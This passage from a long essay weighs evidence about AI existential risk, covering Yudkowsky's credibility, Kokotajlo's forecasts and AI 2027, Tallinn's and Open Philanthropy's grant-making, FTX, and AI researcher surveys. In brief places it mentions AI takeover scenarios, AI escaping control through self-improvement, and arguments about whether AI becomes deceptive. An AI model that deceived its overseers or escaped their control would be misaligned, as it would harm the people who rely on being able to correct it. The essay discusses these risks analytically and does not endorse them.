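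Collier, who is worried about superintelligence herself, makes the most specific objections. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity will get only one real attempt at making a superintelligence safe. This is true if AI goes suddenly from harmless to overwhelming, but much less clear if it improves step by step, and they discuss the sudden leap in only two sentences of the book. They also argue that AI will have strange values because engineers train modern systems instead of writing them line by line. Yet Yudkowsky had already reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand.

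Yudkowsky replied that his arguments do not depend on a sudden leap. He could add that if the danger lies in superintelligence itself, we should not expect a change in engineering methods to remove it. That seems a fair answer to the charge that he ignored new evidence. But if it makes no difference how a system is built, then facts about how engineers build today's systems can't support his conclusion either.

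### Founders judged by their own field

Specialists in AI safety can't easily settle Yudkowsky's standing, because he helped to create their field. Collier thinks it likely that most people who work in it chose to do so because of him, in one way or another, so their respect for him partly reflects whom he persuaded. Phrenologists would likewise have vouched for Franz Gall, who founded phrenology. Goldman's test of agreement works only if the people who agree have made up their own minds, and a founder's recruits are a poor sample of such people.

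This problem weakens agreement with Yudkowsky as evidence more than it weakens disagreement. People who entered the field through his writing had strong reasons to agree with him, yet many came to reject the idea of an intelligence explosion or his near-certainty of doom, and MIRI is now isolated within the field. Their disagreement should therefore count for more than the same opinion from people who never took the subject seriously.

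His defenders can reply that outsiders he did not select have also taken up the idea. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best examples. Both were eminent long before they began to worry about it, and neither owed his career to anyone in AI safety. Hinton has explained his change of mind largely by what recent AI systems could do, so he was not simply repeating what he had read.

In December 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is close to certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. Hinton's support gives outsiders a reason to take the problem seriously, but not to accept that near-certainty. Other outsiders drew nearly the opposite lesson from Yudkowsky. Transformer's *Book Review* describes his warnings about AI's power as intoxicating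 as well as alarming, and turns immediately to the young Greg Brockman, who later co-founded OpenAI. Some outsiders have also become involved in the field. Yudkowsky's writing convinced the programmer Jaan Tallinn, who then funded research in it.

Uptake by outsiders therefore resolves the circularity, but only for the claim that making very capable AI safe is a serious and unsolved problem. For the stronger claims, a reader would need other evidence, which a record of successful predictions might provide.

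### Scoring Kokotajlo's forecast of 2021

Kokotajlo told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that in 2019 he had just left graduate school and joined AI Impacts, a small forecasting group. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT launched, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI starting in 2022. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued this way for each later year. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly.

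The table scores five of its dated claims. The outcomes come mostly from *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview in which Kokotajlo reviews his own hits and misses.

| Year | What Kokotajlo wrote | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue covers this within a year or so | Training costs passed $100 million, and OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $2 billion | Hit |
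| 2024 | Nobody trains anything substantially bigger, and the largest training run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | The number was close, but companies did train some bigger models | Unclear |
| 2024 | New factories start to end the chip shortage | Nearly all the factories ran late, and the shortage got worse | Miss |
| 2025 | Developers care less about making models bigger and more about letting them run longer before they answer | Developers did this, and the resulting models became standard | Hit |
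| 2026 | The internet has split into political territories, each with its own AI-driven censorship and propaganda | Some people moved to partisan platforms, but no such split occurred | Miss |

He also correctly predicted that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026, but his estimate that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots was too low. He expected AI to match expert players of the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Meta's system Cicero played at a high level in 2022, although its opponents did not know they were facing a machine. His more important mistake was expecting developers to produce capable assistants by training language models on games, a part of his story he now calls "totally wrong". They used mathematics, coding and web research instead.

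Someone else scored all the story's predictions for 2022 to 2024. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) lists 35 predictions, of which 19 were right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. Accuracy fell from seven right out of nine for 2022 to seven out of sixteen for 2024. The scorer took about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and counted "the hype is building" as a prediction. He rated the claim about the largest training run among the most impressive, although Kokotajlo later agreed with Collier that companies had trained bigger models. The scorer thought technical claims did better than claims about society, and existential risk depends on both technology and society.

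Even so, Kokotajlo's forecast was remarkable. Few people in 2021 expected text predictors to become chatbots, then systems that reason in writing, and then agents that carry out tasks. He got the order right and most of the dates nearly right. His record is almost the opposite of Brooks's, since Kokotajlo foresaw much of what language models would do but misjudged how long it takes to build a chip factory.

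### Luck, hindsight and who gets remembered

Kokotajlo told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. How lucky he was depends on how many other people were making similar predictions. His story grew out of an exercise he had announced in June 2021 in *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021). Participants would write future histories and criticise the implausible parts of each other's. Only his became famous. Suppose that 50 people had written such stories and that each had a 2 per cent chance of doing this well by luck alone. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent, and people would now be discussing whoever did.

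Nobody knows how many people attempted such forecasts and were forgotten. Kokotajlo challenged anyone who later held the story's errors against him to produce something they had written in 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. That is a good answer to a critic who claims to have known better, but it doesn't show how many others tried. People mostly go back to forecasts that were already influential. *How did Leo do?* (2026), for instance, checks a widely read 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had predicted human-level AI by 2027.

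The 35 predictions are also not independent of one another. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that the public, AI experts and even generalists with excellent forecasting records had nearly all expected too little. Someone who assumed fast progress would therefore get many predictions right at once. Kokotajlo may have had two or three good ideas, chiefly that bigger models would keep improving and that developers would turn them into agents, and he deserves credit for those rather than for nineteen separate ones.

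Hindsight also makes Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions look more accurate. He wrote of "bureaucracies", meaning programs that combine many calls to a language model, and a reader today recognises the software around modern AI agents. That reading is fair, but a reader in 2021 could not have said which products would count. Friends may also judge his record generously. Scott Alexander wrote "He got it all right" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, before listing errors about chip export controls, Diplomacy and propaganda. Alexander was introducing a new forecast that he and Kokotajlo had written together.

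Kokotajlo himself pointed out the largest gap in the record. In a later comment on *What 2026 Looks Like*, he explained that he had drafted but never finished a chapter for 2027 in which AI takes over. He wanted readers to know that the trends behind the accurate chapters also led there. They may, but the published chapters test only his sense of what developers would build, while the 2027 chapter depends on what goals a much more capable system would have and whether people could stop it.

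### *AI 2027* and its changing dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI agents speed up AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows within months. The scenario has two endings, and in one of them AI wipes out humanity. The forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates, which they thought as likely to be too early as too late, were somewhat later because such forecasts have a long tail of slower possibilities. Many readers missed the distinction, and in November 2025 the team added a note to explain it.

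Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his earlier success should raise confidence in the new scenario, and he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He said the new scenario covers fewer years but more technological changes, including large teams of AIs, AIs that keep learning as they work, new designs, and an intelligence explosion. If each of these four changes had an 80 per cent chance of happening on time, given that the ones before it did, the chance of all four happening on time would be about 41 per cent.

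In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal also published a long critique of the model behind the dates. The model extrapolated the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and in one version each doubling of that length took 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the next takes 5.4 and the one after that 4.86, and the infinite series adds up to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months. The curve therefore reaches tasks of infinite length in five years, almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start. The forecast depended mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, which the historical data were too thin to establish. Kokotajlo's team has since conceded serious weaknesses in the method, and now gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers.

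The dates have moved a good deal. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, and superintelligence around 2034. The following month Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, and later raised the figure to 75 per cent. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

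Then on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 after all. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. METR, which tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI caused most of the speed-up. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. If the central estimate is correct, the acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario.

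Revisions in both directions are a good sign, because a forecaster who could predict the direction of the next revision should already have made it. They also show that the evidence only loosely constrained the date. A reader who responded to the team's forecasts by reorganising their life around 2027 in April 2025, relaxing in January and panicking in November would have done better to keep a wide range of dates in mind throughout.

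### Does advocacy damage judgment?

Many scientists fear that they will lose the public's trust if they campaign. In 2014 John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University tested this by showing more than 1,200 American adults the biography of an invented climate scientist and one of his Facebook posts. The posts ranged from a plain finding about carbon dioxide to calls for particular policies. One of the team describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust?*. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* reports that the scientist lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power stations, and then only slightly. When the study appeared, the climate scientist Simon Donner cautioned in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) that scientists should not take it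 as permission to say anything they liked.

Later experiments tested stronger forms of campaigning. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, found among 2,856 Americans that a scientist who joined a protest was no less credible than one who only endorsed it, though both had taken a side. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, compared activists with scientists who stayed out of activism. Attending rallies and writing to politicians lowered a scientist's perceived competence by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect. Being arrested for blocking trains lowered a scientist's perceived expertise by 0.63, and participants' trust in the findings fell from 8.15 to 6.71 on a ten-point scale.

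These experiments measured what audiences think of advocates. They could not test whether advocates are wrong more often, because the scientists were invented. Participants in the last study knew nothing about the quality of either scientist's research. They knew that one scientist organised street protests, urged drastic action and had been arrested, while the other taught classes and organised a lecture series, and these differences affected their trust in the findings. *Values in environmental research* found some evidence that people's view of a scientist also depends on whether the conclusions go against the scientist's stated values. That cue is more sensible, because a conclusion that the speaker would rather not have reached is less likely to be wishful thinking.

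Advocacy probably affects judgment. Someone who has publicly warned of a catastrophe will find it embarrassing to retreat, may have followers and donors who like the warning, and may have built their identity around it. But a person who sincerely expected a catastrophe and kept quiet would be hard to admire. Biased people and honest people who take their own conclusions seriously would both speak out, so advocacy alone is weak evidence of bias. How someone responds when the evidence changes is more informative.

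Yudkowsky once changed his mind even though it meant giving up the project for which he had founded his institute, MIRI. Since then engineers have replaced almost every feature of the AI he first had in mind, but his conclusion has not changed. He may have been right from the start, but a change of mind now would harm MIRI. Scott Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that, while he was giving out grants, he asked MIRI what it had that better-staffed groups did not, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". Announcing that it is less sure would weaken that case for supporting it.

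Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. This is strong evidence that he is sincere, but it isn't evidence that he is right. His revisions are better evidence about his judgment. In January he lengthened his forecast, although the title of his best-known work, AI 2027, made that awkward and newspapers reported the delay. In November he shortened it again, which suits the title, so that revision needs closer checking. The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If warnings like his persuade governments to do that, 2027 will pass without testing the forecast.

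## Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy: how funders inform themselves

Jaan Tallinn, the programmer won over by Yudkowsky's writing, has spent much of his fortune on research into existential risk. Open Philanthropy, a foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has spent far more. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* put its wealth at $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety. Both had to decide what to believe about AI years before anyone could know who was right. Tallinn read, argued with researchers, and eventually delegated many of his grant decisions to people he chose. Open Philanthropy hired its own researchers and paid outsiders to challenge its conclusions.

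### What persuaded Tallinn

Tallinn is an Estonian who helped write the file-sharing program Kazaa and then Skype, which he co-founded and where he was one of the first engineers. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, traces Tallinn's fears about AI to his early investment in the London AI company DeepMind. Tallinn himself, in Effective Altruism Global's *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat (2018)*, credits Yudkowsky's posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, which introduced him to the idea of an intelligence explosion, or what he calls recursive self-improvement. He then got to know the people at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called.

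Tallinn tested their arguments much as he would test code. A programmer has to specify every step, so he looked for places where an argument relied on a metaphor instead of steps a machine could in principle carry out. If he found no bug, he gave the argument some probability of being right. He says programming also taught him humility, because programmers are often sure a fix will work until they run it.

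Debugging an argument is a good way to catch a bad inference, but it doesn't catch a false premise, just as a program without bugs still gives the wrong answer if someone enters the wrong numbers. Whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to escape control depends on how hard each improvement is, and nobody could have learned that by inspecting the argument. Tallinn could also debug only the arguments he came across, and experts who thought the whole idea silly had little reason to write out their objections for him.

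By 2018 Tallinn had added a scenario in which deep learning produces systems that match or surpass people but do not understand their own workings. People would no longer be the best planners on the planet, even though such systems would not suddenly improve themselves in a laboratory. Tallinn said he missed having one crisp idea of what might go wrong, and he had paid for a project in Berkeley to reconcile the competing ones. So far AI has developed more like the scenario he added than the one that first convinced him.

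Tallinn was less accurate about business. In the same conversation, he said that companies planning to do fundamental AI research and then profit from it almost never succeeded, because they were pursuing two goals at once. OpenAI and Anthropic have since done both on an enormous scale. Tallinn must have reconsidered, because he led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

On Collins and Evans's scale, Tallinn has contributory expertise in software but no research record in machine learning. After more than a decade of talking with AI safety researchers, he probably has interactional expertise in their arguments, although nobody has tested him as Collins tested himself. When asked how other donors could help, he deferred to the careers charity 80,000 Hours and said his own advice would be worse.

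### Lending a reputation and owning shares

Tallinn noticed that the reputation he had gained from his career could help draw attention to ideas that respectable people ignored. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price. Price had heard the arguments many times, but according to Tallinn, he began to take them seriously only because someone known for being practical about software took them seriously. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts.

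Tallinn got the idea from Yudkowsky, and Price paid attention because of Tallinn, so an outsider shouldn't count their agreement as three independent opinions. It is stronger evidence if Price then examined the arguments himself, as a philosopher presumably would. But someone who believes the danger is real because Cambridge has a centre for studying it is partly relying on how Tallinn, a programmer, judged Yudkowsky's blog posts.

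Tallinn has since sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI and the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Goldman argued that a credential is only as good as the process behind it, and officials fill such panels partly to represent companies, campaigners and different countries. Tallinn's seats show that governments thought him worth hearing, but not that anyone checked his views on extinction.

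He also owns shares in the industry he warns about. Hsu's podcast description, *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, says he invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic. Investing gives him access to people who build advanced AI, but also a reason to want their companies to succeed. His warnings seem to run against that interest, which counts in his favour. But his charitable and financial interests aren't always easy to separate. Kahn reports that Tallinn gave the London company Faculty cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 for safety research while his investment company held just under 9 per cent of Faculty's shares.

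Tallinn has said he sees a significant chance that the human economy won't survive human-level AI, in which case there is no point in dying rich, so he decided to give more, and faster. That is good evidence that he is sincere, but it required evaluating dozens of research groups, which one person can't do well.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides his money

Tallinn's answer was to delegate to several people at once without requiring them to agree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises much of his giving, calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". It works roughly like this:

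1. Tallinn chooses a group of "recommenders", who read the applications and declare any conflicts of interest.
2. Each recommender enters a curve for each applicant, showing how much good the first dollar would do and how quickly the value of further dollars falls.
3. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
4. Tallinn enters similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much money he wants to entrust to each of them.
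5. Software simulates the recommenders spending their shares, and Tallinn can adjust the result.

In a 2021 round, the simulated recommenders took turns giving $1,000 to whatever each thought most valuable at that point. Suppose instead that two recommenders, Ann and Ben, each have $300,000 and spend it $100,000 at a time. The table shows how much good they think each successive $100,000 would do at three laboratories.

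| Laboratory | Ann's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| X | 9, then 6, then 3 | 1, then 0, then 0 |
| Y | 5, then 2, then 0 | 4, then 2, then 0 |
| Z | 0, then 0, then 0 | 10, then 7, then 3 |

Ann goes first and funds X, then Ben funds Z. They do the same on their second turns, since a second payment to X is still worth 6 to Ann and a second payment to Z is worth 7 to Ben. Ann's third payment goes to Y, which is worth 5 to her, while another payment to X would be worth only 3. Ben would have valued Y's first $100,000 at 4, but Ann has just paid it and the next $100,000 is worth only 2 to him, so he funds Z a third time. X ends up with $200,000, Y with $100,000 and Z with $300,000.

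Z gets the most money even though Ann thinks it worthless. If the software had averaged their values before spending anything, each laboratory would have received $200,000. If Tallinn trusted Ann more and gave her $400,000 and Ben $200,000, X would get $300,000, Y $100,000 and Z $200,000. The process lets a minority back an idea that the majority would reject, which seems sensible in a young field where nobody knows which research will matter. But a grant may reflect one person's enthusiasm, so outsiders should not read it as a panel's verdict.

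Real rounds produce similar splits. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists recommendations worth $34.33 million from twelve recommenders in three groups. The total recommended for MIRI was $1,607,000. One group of three people recommended $1,561,000, and the main group of six recommended only $46,000, although Nate Soares and another of MIRI's leaders belonged to it. Recommenders could not fund organisations in which they had a conflict of interest, at least in the 2021 round. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project was recommended about $2 million, mostly by the main group.

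Delegation spares Tallinn from judging every project, but he still has to decide whose judgment to trust, which is the problem that Goldman's novice faces. In 2025 the three people who favoured MIRI directed $13.99 million, compared with an advance estimate of $2 million to $4 million. Another group of three, which concentrated on fairness, directed $1.8 million. Those totals depended partly on how far Tallinn chose to defer to each person. He is better protected against a single bad adviser than a donor who has only one, but if he picks people who share a mistake, the software will still allocate his money according to their judgments.

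### Biological anchors

Open Philanthropy informed itself more as a university department would. In 2020 it asked Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher on its staff, when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. She released the result that September as *Draft report on AI timelines*. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, notes that the report was more than 200 pages long and still a draft.

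Cotra compared the computation developers would need to train a transformative system with the computation they could afford in each future year. The affordable amount depended on how much developers were willing to spend, how fast computing got cheaper, and how much training methods improved. Transformative AI would become affordable once that amount reached the amount needed.

Nobody knew how much computation was needed, so Cotra borrowed estimates from biology, which gave the report its nickname, "biological anchors". They ranged from the computation a human brain performs while a child grows up, about 10²⁴ calculations, to all the computation that animals' nervous systems had performed over the whole of evolution. The estimates in between were for training a neural network comparable to the brain, and depended on whether it had to learn from tasks lasting seconds or years. She weighted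 each anchor by how plausible she found it, and reserved 10 per cent for the possibility that they were all far too low.

The combined forecast gave transformative AI about a 10 per cent chance by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052, and nearly 80 per cent by 2100. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. She had decided that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to be transformative, since it could help to develop everything else. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

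Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, finds that Cotra's report was right about surprisingly many difficult things. AI did improve mainly because companies used much more computation, and Cotra came close in predicting their spending. Even her strange anchors mattered little, since the high and low ones roughly cancelled out. But her forecast date in the 2050s no longer looked plausible.

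Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that better methods would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, when the true figure was about 200 per cent. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, where the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68 per cent a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers find it easier to optimise for a narrow test. In fact, methods had improved faster at the frontier, where more was left to discover.

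A small error in a growth rate becomes a large one over decades. In 2020 the most advanced model had used about 10²³ calculations. Suppose that transformative AI needs a trillion (10¹²) times as much effective computation (computation adjusted for better methods). If effective computation grows 3.6-fold a year, as the early models assumed, this takes 12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6, or about 22 years. At the measured rate of 10.7-fold a year, it takes about 12 years. Cotra's median was later than the 22-year figure suggests, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow. In 2025 John Crox put measured rates into a successor to her model and got a date of 2030.

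Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on improvements in methods than on any other main part of the model. Outsiders could therefore see which number was weak, and a blogger called Nostalgebraist pointed it out. The best argument for funder research of this kind is that others can correct it. A donor who had simply announced that AI was 30 years away would have given critics nothing to correct. However, in her published forecast Cotra gave less than a 10 per cent chance that AI would arrive as early as many people now expect, so anyone who relied on it would have been much too sure that there was time.

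Cotra was also investigating a claim that her employer had already acted on. In 2016 the foundation's Holden Karnofsky had argued for making AI a priority partly because he thought transformative AI had at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. Her report supported him by putting the chance at around 15 per cent. Nothing suggests that she adjusted her estimate to agree with his, but an employee's confirmation should count for less than an outsider's. In 2022 she mentioned that she faced other pressures. A big revision would make her earlier views look unreasonable, and most of her friends already expected transformative AI soon and had built their careers on that expectation.

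She has since moved to METR, which tests AI systems. In January 2026 she estimated a 10 per cent chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research that year. By March she thought her January forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

### Did the late date misdirect the money?

Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025) accuses Open Philanthropy of letting bad estimates control its grants. As he saw it, the foundation expected AI in about 30 years and put the chance of ruin at 10 per cent or less, and its staff had told him that applicants should expect decisions based roughly on those estimates. He compares the foundation to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship who, while others shout for everyone to get to the lifeboats, announces that his expert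 analysis gives a 10 per cent chance of sinking within the week.

Karnofsky, who oversaw the foundation's AI work from 2016 to 2022, replied that a poor forecast need not lead to poor decisions. He had thought even a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 justified urgent action, and he had spent a lot of time asking what the foundation should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He also thought the people with the shortest timelines would have spent the money worse, because many of them wanted less work on policy. He now thinks transformative AI will more likely than not arrive by about 2031.

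Karnofsky seems at least partly right about the grants. If money can do more good when AI comes early, a sensible funder will prepare mainly for that case even while thinking it unlikely, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Yudkowsky's record on dates isn't clearly better. In 2017 he bet at even odds, not entirely seriously, that AI would kill everyone by 2030.

But he also complained about reputation, and that complaint is stronger. A researcher who defended the foundation in the same discussion agreed that some communities deferred to it heavily, and guessed that this was more because they thought its staff reasoned well than because it had money. Those people may have adopted a median in the 2050s without Karnofsky's habit of planning for much earlier dates, so the forecast could have misled them even if the foundation used it cautiously.

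### Paying critics to change the funder's mind

Two funders tried to find their mistakes by offering prizes. In September 2022 the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its probabilities about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour, and invited anyone to change them. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) thought it quite possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", and said that better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars.

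| Question | Fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If people develop AGI by 2070, will loss of control over it cause an existential catastrophe? | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| Will people develop AGI by 2043? | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| Will people develop AGI by 2100? | 60% | 30% | not offered |

The probabilities were Beckstead's own. He and his colleagues acknowledged that people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on a problem might not admit that it was unimportant. They therefore planned to have some of the entries reviewed by a panel of superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. If the panel thought that the fund had overlooked an entry that deserved one of the big prizes, the entrant would get at least $200,000. FTX collapsed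 seven weeks later, so nobody found out whether this safeguard worked.

Open Philanthropy took over the idea and ran a smaller contest in 2023, awarding $225,000 to six winners. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reported 135 entries. Quintin Pope won one of the two $50,000 first prizes for arguing that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI's abilities to increase suddenly while its good behaviour fails to keep up. David Wheaton won $37,500 for arguing that AI has less than a 1 per cent chance of becoming deceptive by default.

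The other first prize went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow for an argument based on financial markets. If investors expected transformative AI within 30 years, they would expect either to be much richer or to die, and both would give them less reason to save. Borrowers would then have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings, but rates were not high. So either transformative AI was not close, or many people with a lot of money at stake were wrong. Several readers thought the second explanation was obviously correct, because hardly any investors had considered the question.

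The winners did not change the judges' minds much. Jason Schukraft, who announced the results, wrote on a copy of the announcement that he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". The judges had looked for the best challenges to the foundation's opinions, so the winners were naturally more sceptical of the danger than the judges were. The judges did not endorse every winning argument or say which ones had persuaded them, so readers could not tell what the foundation had learned.

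This doesn't prove that their minds were closed. A consistent judge's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold after hearing the evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. Beckstead gave AGI by 2043 a 20 per cent chance, so he should have thought the chance of being persuaded to raise that to 75 per cent or more was at most 0.20 ÷ 0.75, or about 27 per cent. People who had studied the question for years had probably already allowed for most of the familiar arguments.

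Marius Hobbhahn, now at the safety laboratory Apollo Research, argued in an essay that biological anchors underestimated how fast training methods were improving. Astral Codex Ten credits him with being right, although he had two more years of data than Cotra. The essay seems to have been entered in the contest, but it did not win. The prizes went mostly to people who thought the foundation was too worried about AI, even though its most important measurable mistake was expecting AI too late.

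Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters had argued about extinction. The foundation called the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. It deserves credit for rewarding an unwelcome result, but the institute was not a complete outsider, because the foundation had recommended $6.3 million in grants for its future research.

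### How much a funder's opinion should count

A big funder has some advantages over a specialist. Researchers are willing to talk to it, so it can compare many fields and hear objections that a machine-learning engineer might never hear. It can also pay people to study a question that belongs to no single discipline, as Open Philanthropy did when it helped biologists investigate mirror bacteria. Because Tallinn had no academic career to lose, he could say that AI might end humanity at a time when respectable computer scientists were afraid to. Both he and Open Philanthropy have also spent large sums acting on their beliefs.

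However, funders choose their own advisers, and what they learn depends on the quality of those advisers. Funders are free from academic incentives, but they also have no referees to check their views. Applicants have a reason to agree with a donor, so a donor who hears the same view from twenty grantees may be hearing their own view repeated. Some Open Philanthropy staff understood this. A researcher at a Berkeley centre that it funded recalled asking a staff member for an opinion and getting no answer, because the staff member did not want grantees to adopt the foundation's beliefs.

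Large gifts are good evidence of what donors believe but poor evidence that they are right. Traders make or lose money depending on whether they judge a share price correctly. Donors who pay to prevent a catastrophe don't get their money back either way, and if no catastrophe comes, nobody can easily tell whether the grants prevented it or the danger was never real. A funder that publishes its reasoning, as Open Philanthropy did with Cotra's report, gives outsiders a better basis for judging its views than its wealth does.

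### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, might have looked like an ideal funder until the company collapsed in November 2022. He was extremely rich, talked in probabilities and, according to Fortune (2022), tried to brand himself as the world's "most generous billionaire". That November, customers rushed to withdraw their money and FTX could not pay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud for taking customers' deposits, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

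Tallinn's fortune at least shows that he helped build software that hundreds of millions of people wanted. Bankman-Fried's apparent wealth did not show even that kind of competence, because much of it was other people's money. His confidence about odds did not show competence either, because someone can talk fluently about expected value while misjudging or concealing the risk that their own company will fail.

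The collapse also counts against the fund's staff, though less severely. They had published probabilities for events as far away as 2100 but did not foresee that their money would be gone in seven weeks. They can fairly answer that professional investors missed the fraud too, and that forged accounts have no bearing on whether an argument about AI is sound. Still, they had offered prizes for scrutiny of their assumptions about AI but not of their assumption that FTX was honest, and grant applicants had strong reasons not to question it.

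Much of the harm fell on people who had not made the mistake. Customers could not withdraw their savings, and researchers lost grants the fund had promised them. Beckstead told people writing essays for the worldview prize that they would probably never be paid, and suggested that they save their work for Open Philanthropy's contest.

The fund's advisers were also a small group. Fortune reported that $15 million had gone to Longview, an organisation whose website listed two of the fund's own people as advisers: Beckstead, its chief executive, and the philosopher William MacAskill, who also advised the fund. The fund may have had good reasons for the grant, since few people knew the field and the same names kept turning up. But anyone who treated the Future Fund and Longview as independent authorities on existential risk would have counted some of the same people twice.

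## Surveys and open letters: what agreement among AI researchers shows

Outsiders who cannot decide between Brooks, Yudkowsky and Tallinn can ask what AI researchers in general think. Goldman counted agreement among experts as evidence, and people have tried to measure it with surveys and open letters. Surveys also record disagreement, whereas a letter lists only the people who signed, and they may have known which famous colleagues had signed before them.

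### What researchers said in 2023

In October 2023 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues tried to survey everyone who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They wrote to 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for a response, and heard from 2,778 people, or 15 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that each person saw one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

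| What could cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power? | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. The people who saw the narrower question, in the second row, gave higher answers, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than all the ways together. The two means differ by 3.2 percentage points, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that big between random groups of this size. Perhaps naming a cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

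Wording affected the forecast dates even more. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it did not give an even chance of the same for every occupation until 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. People who give such answers are probably not reporting a settled belief. In another study, which Grace and colleagues discuss, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of other unlikely events.

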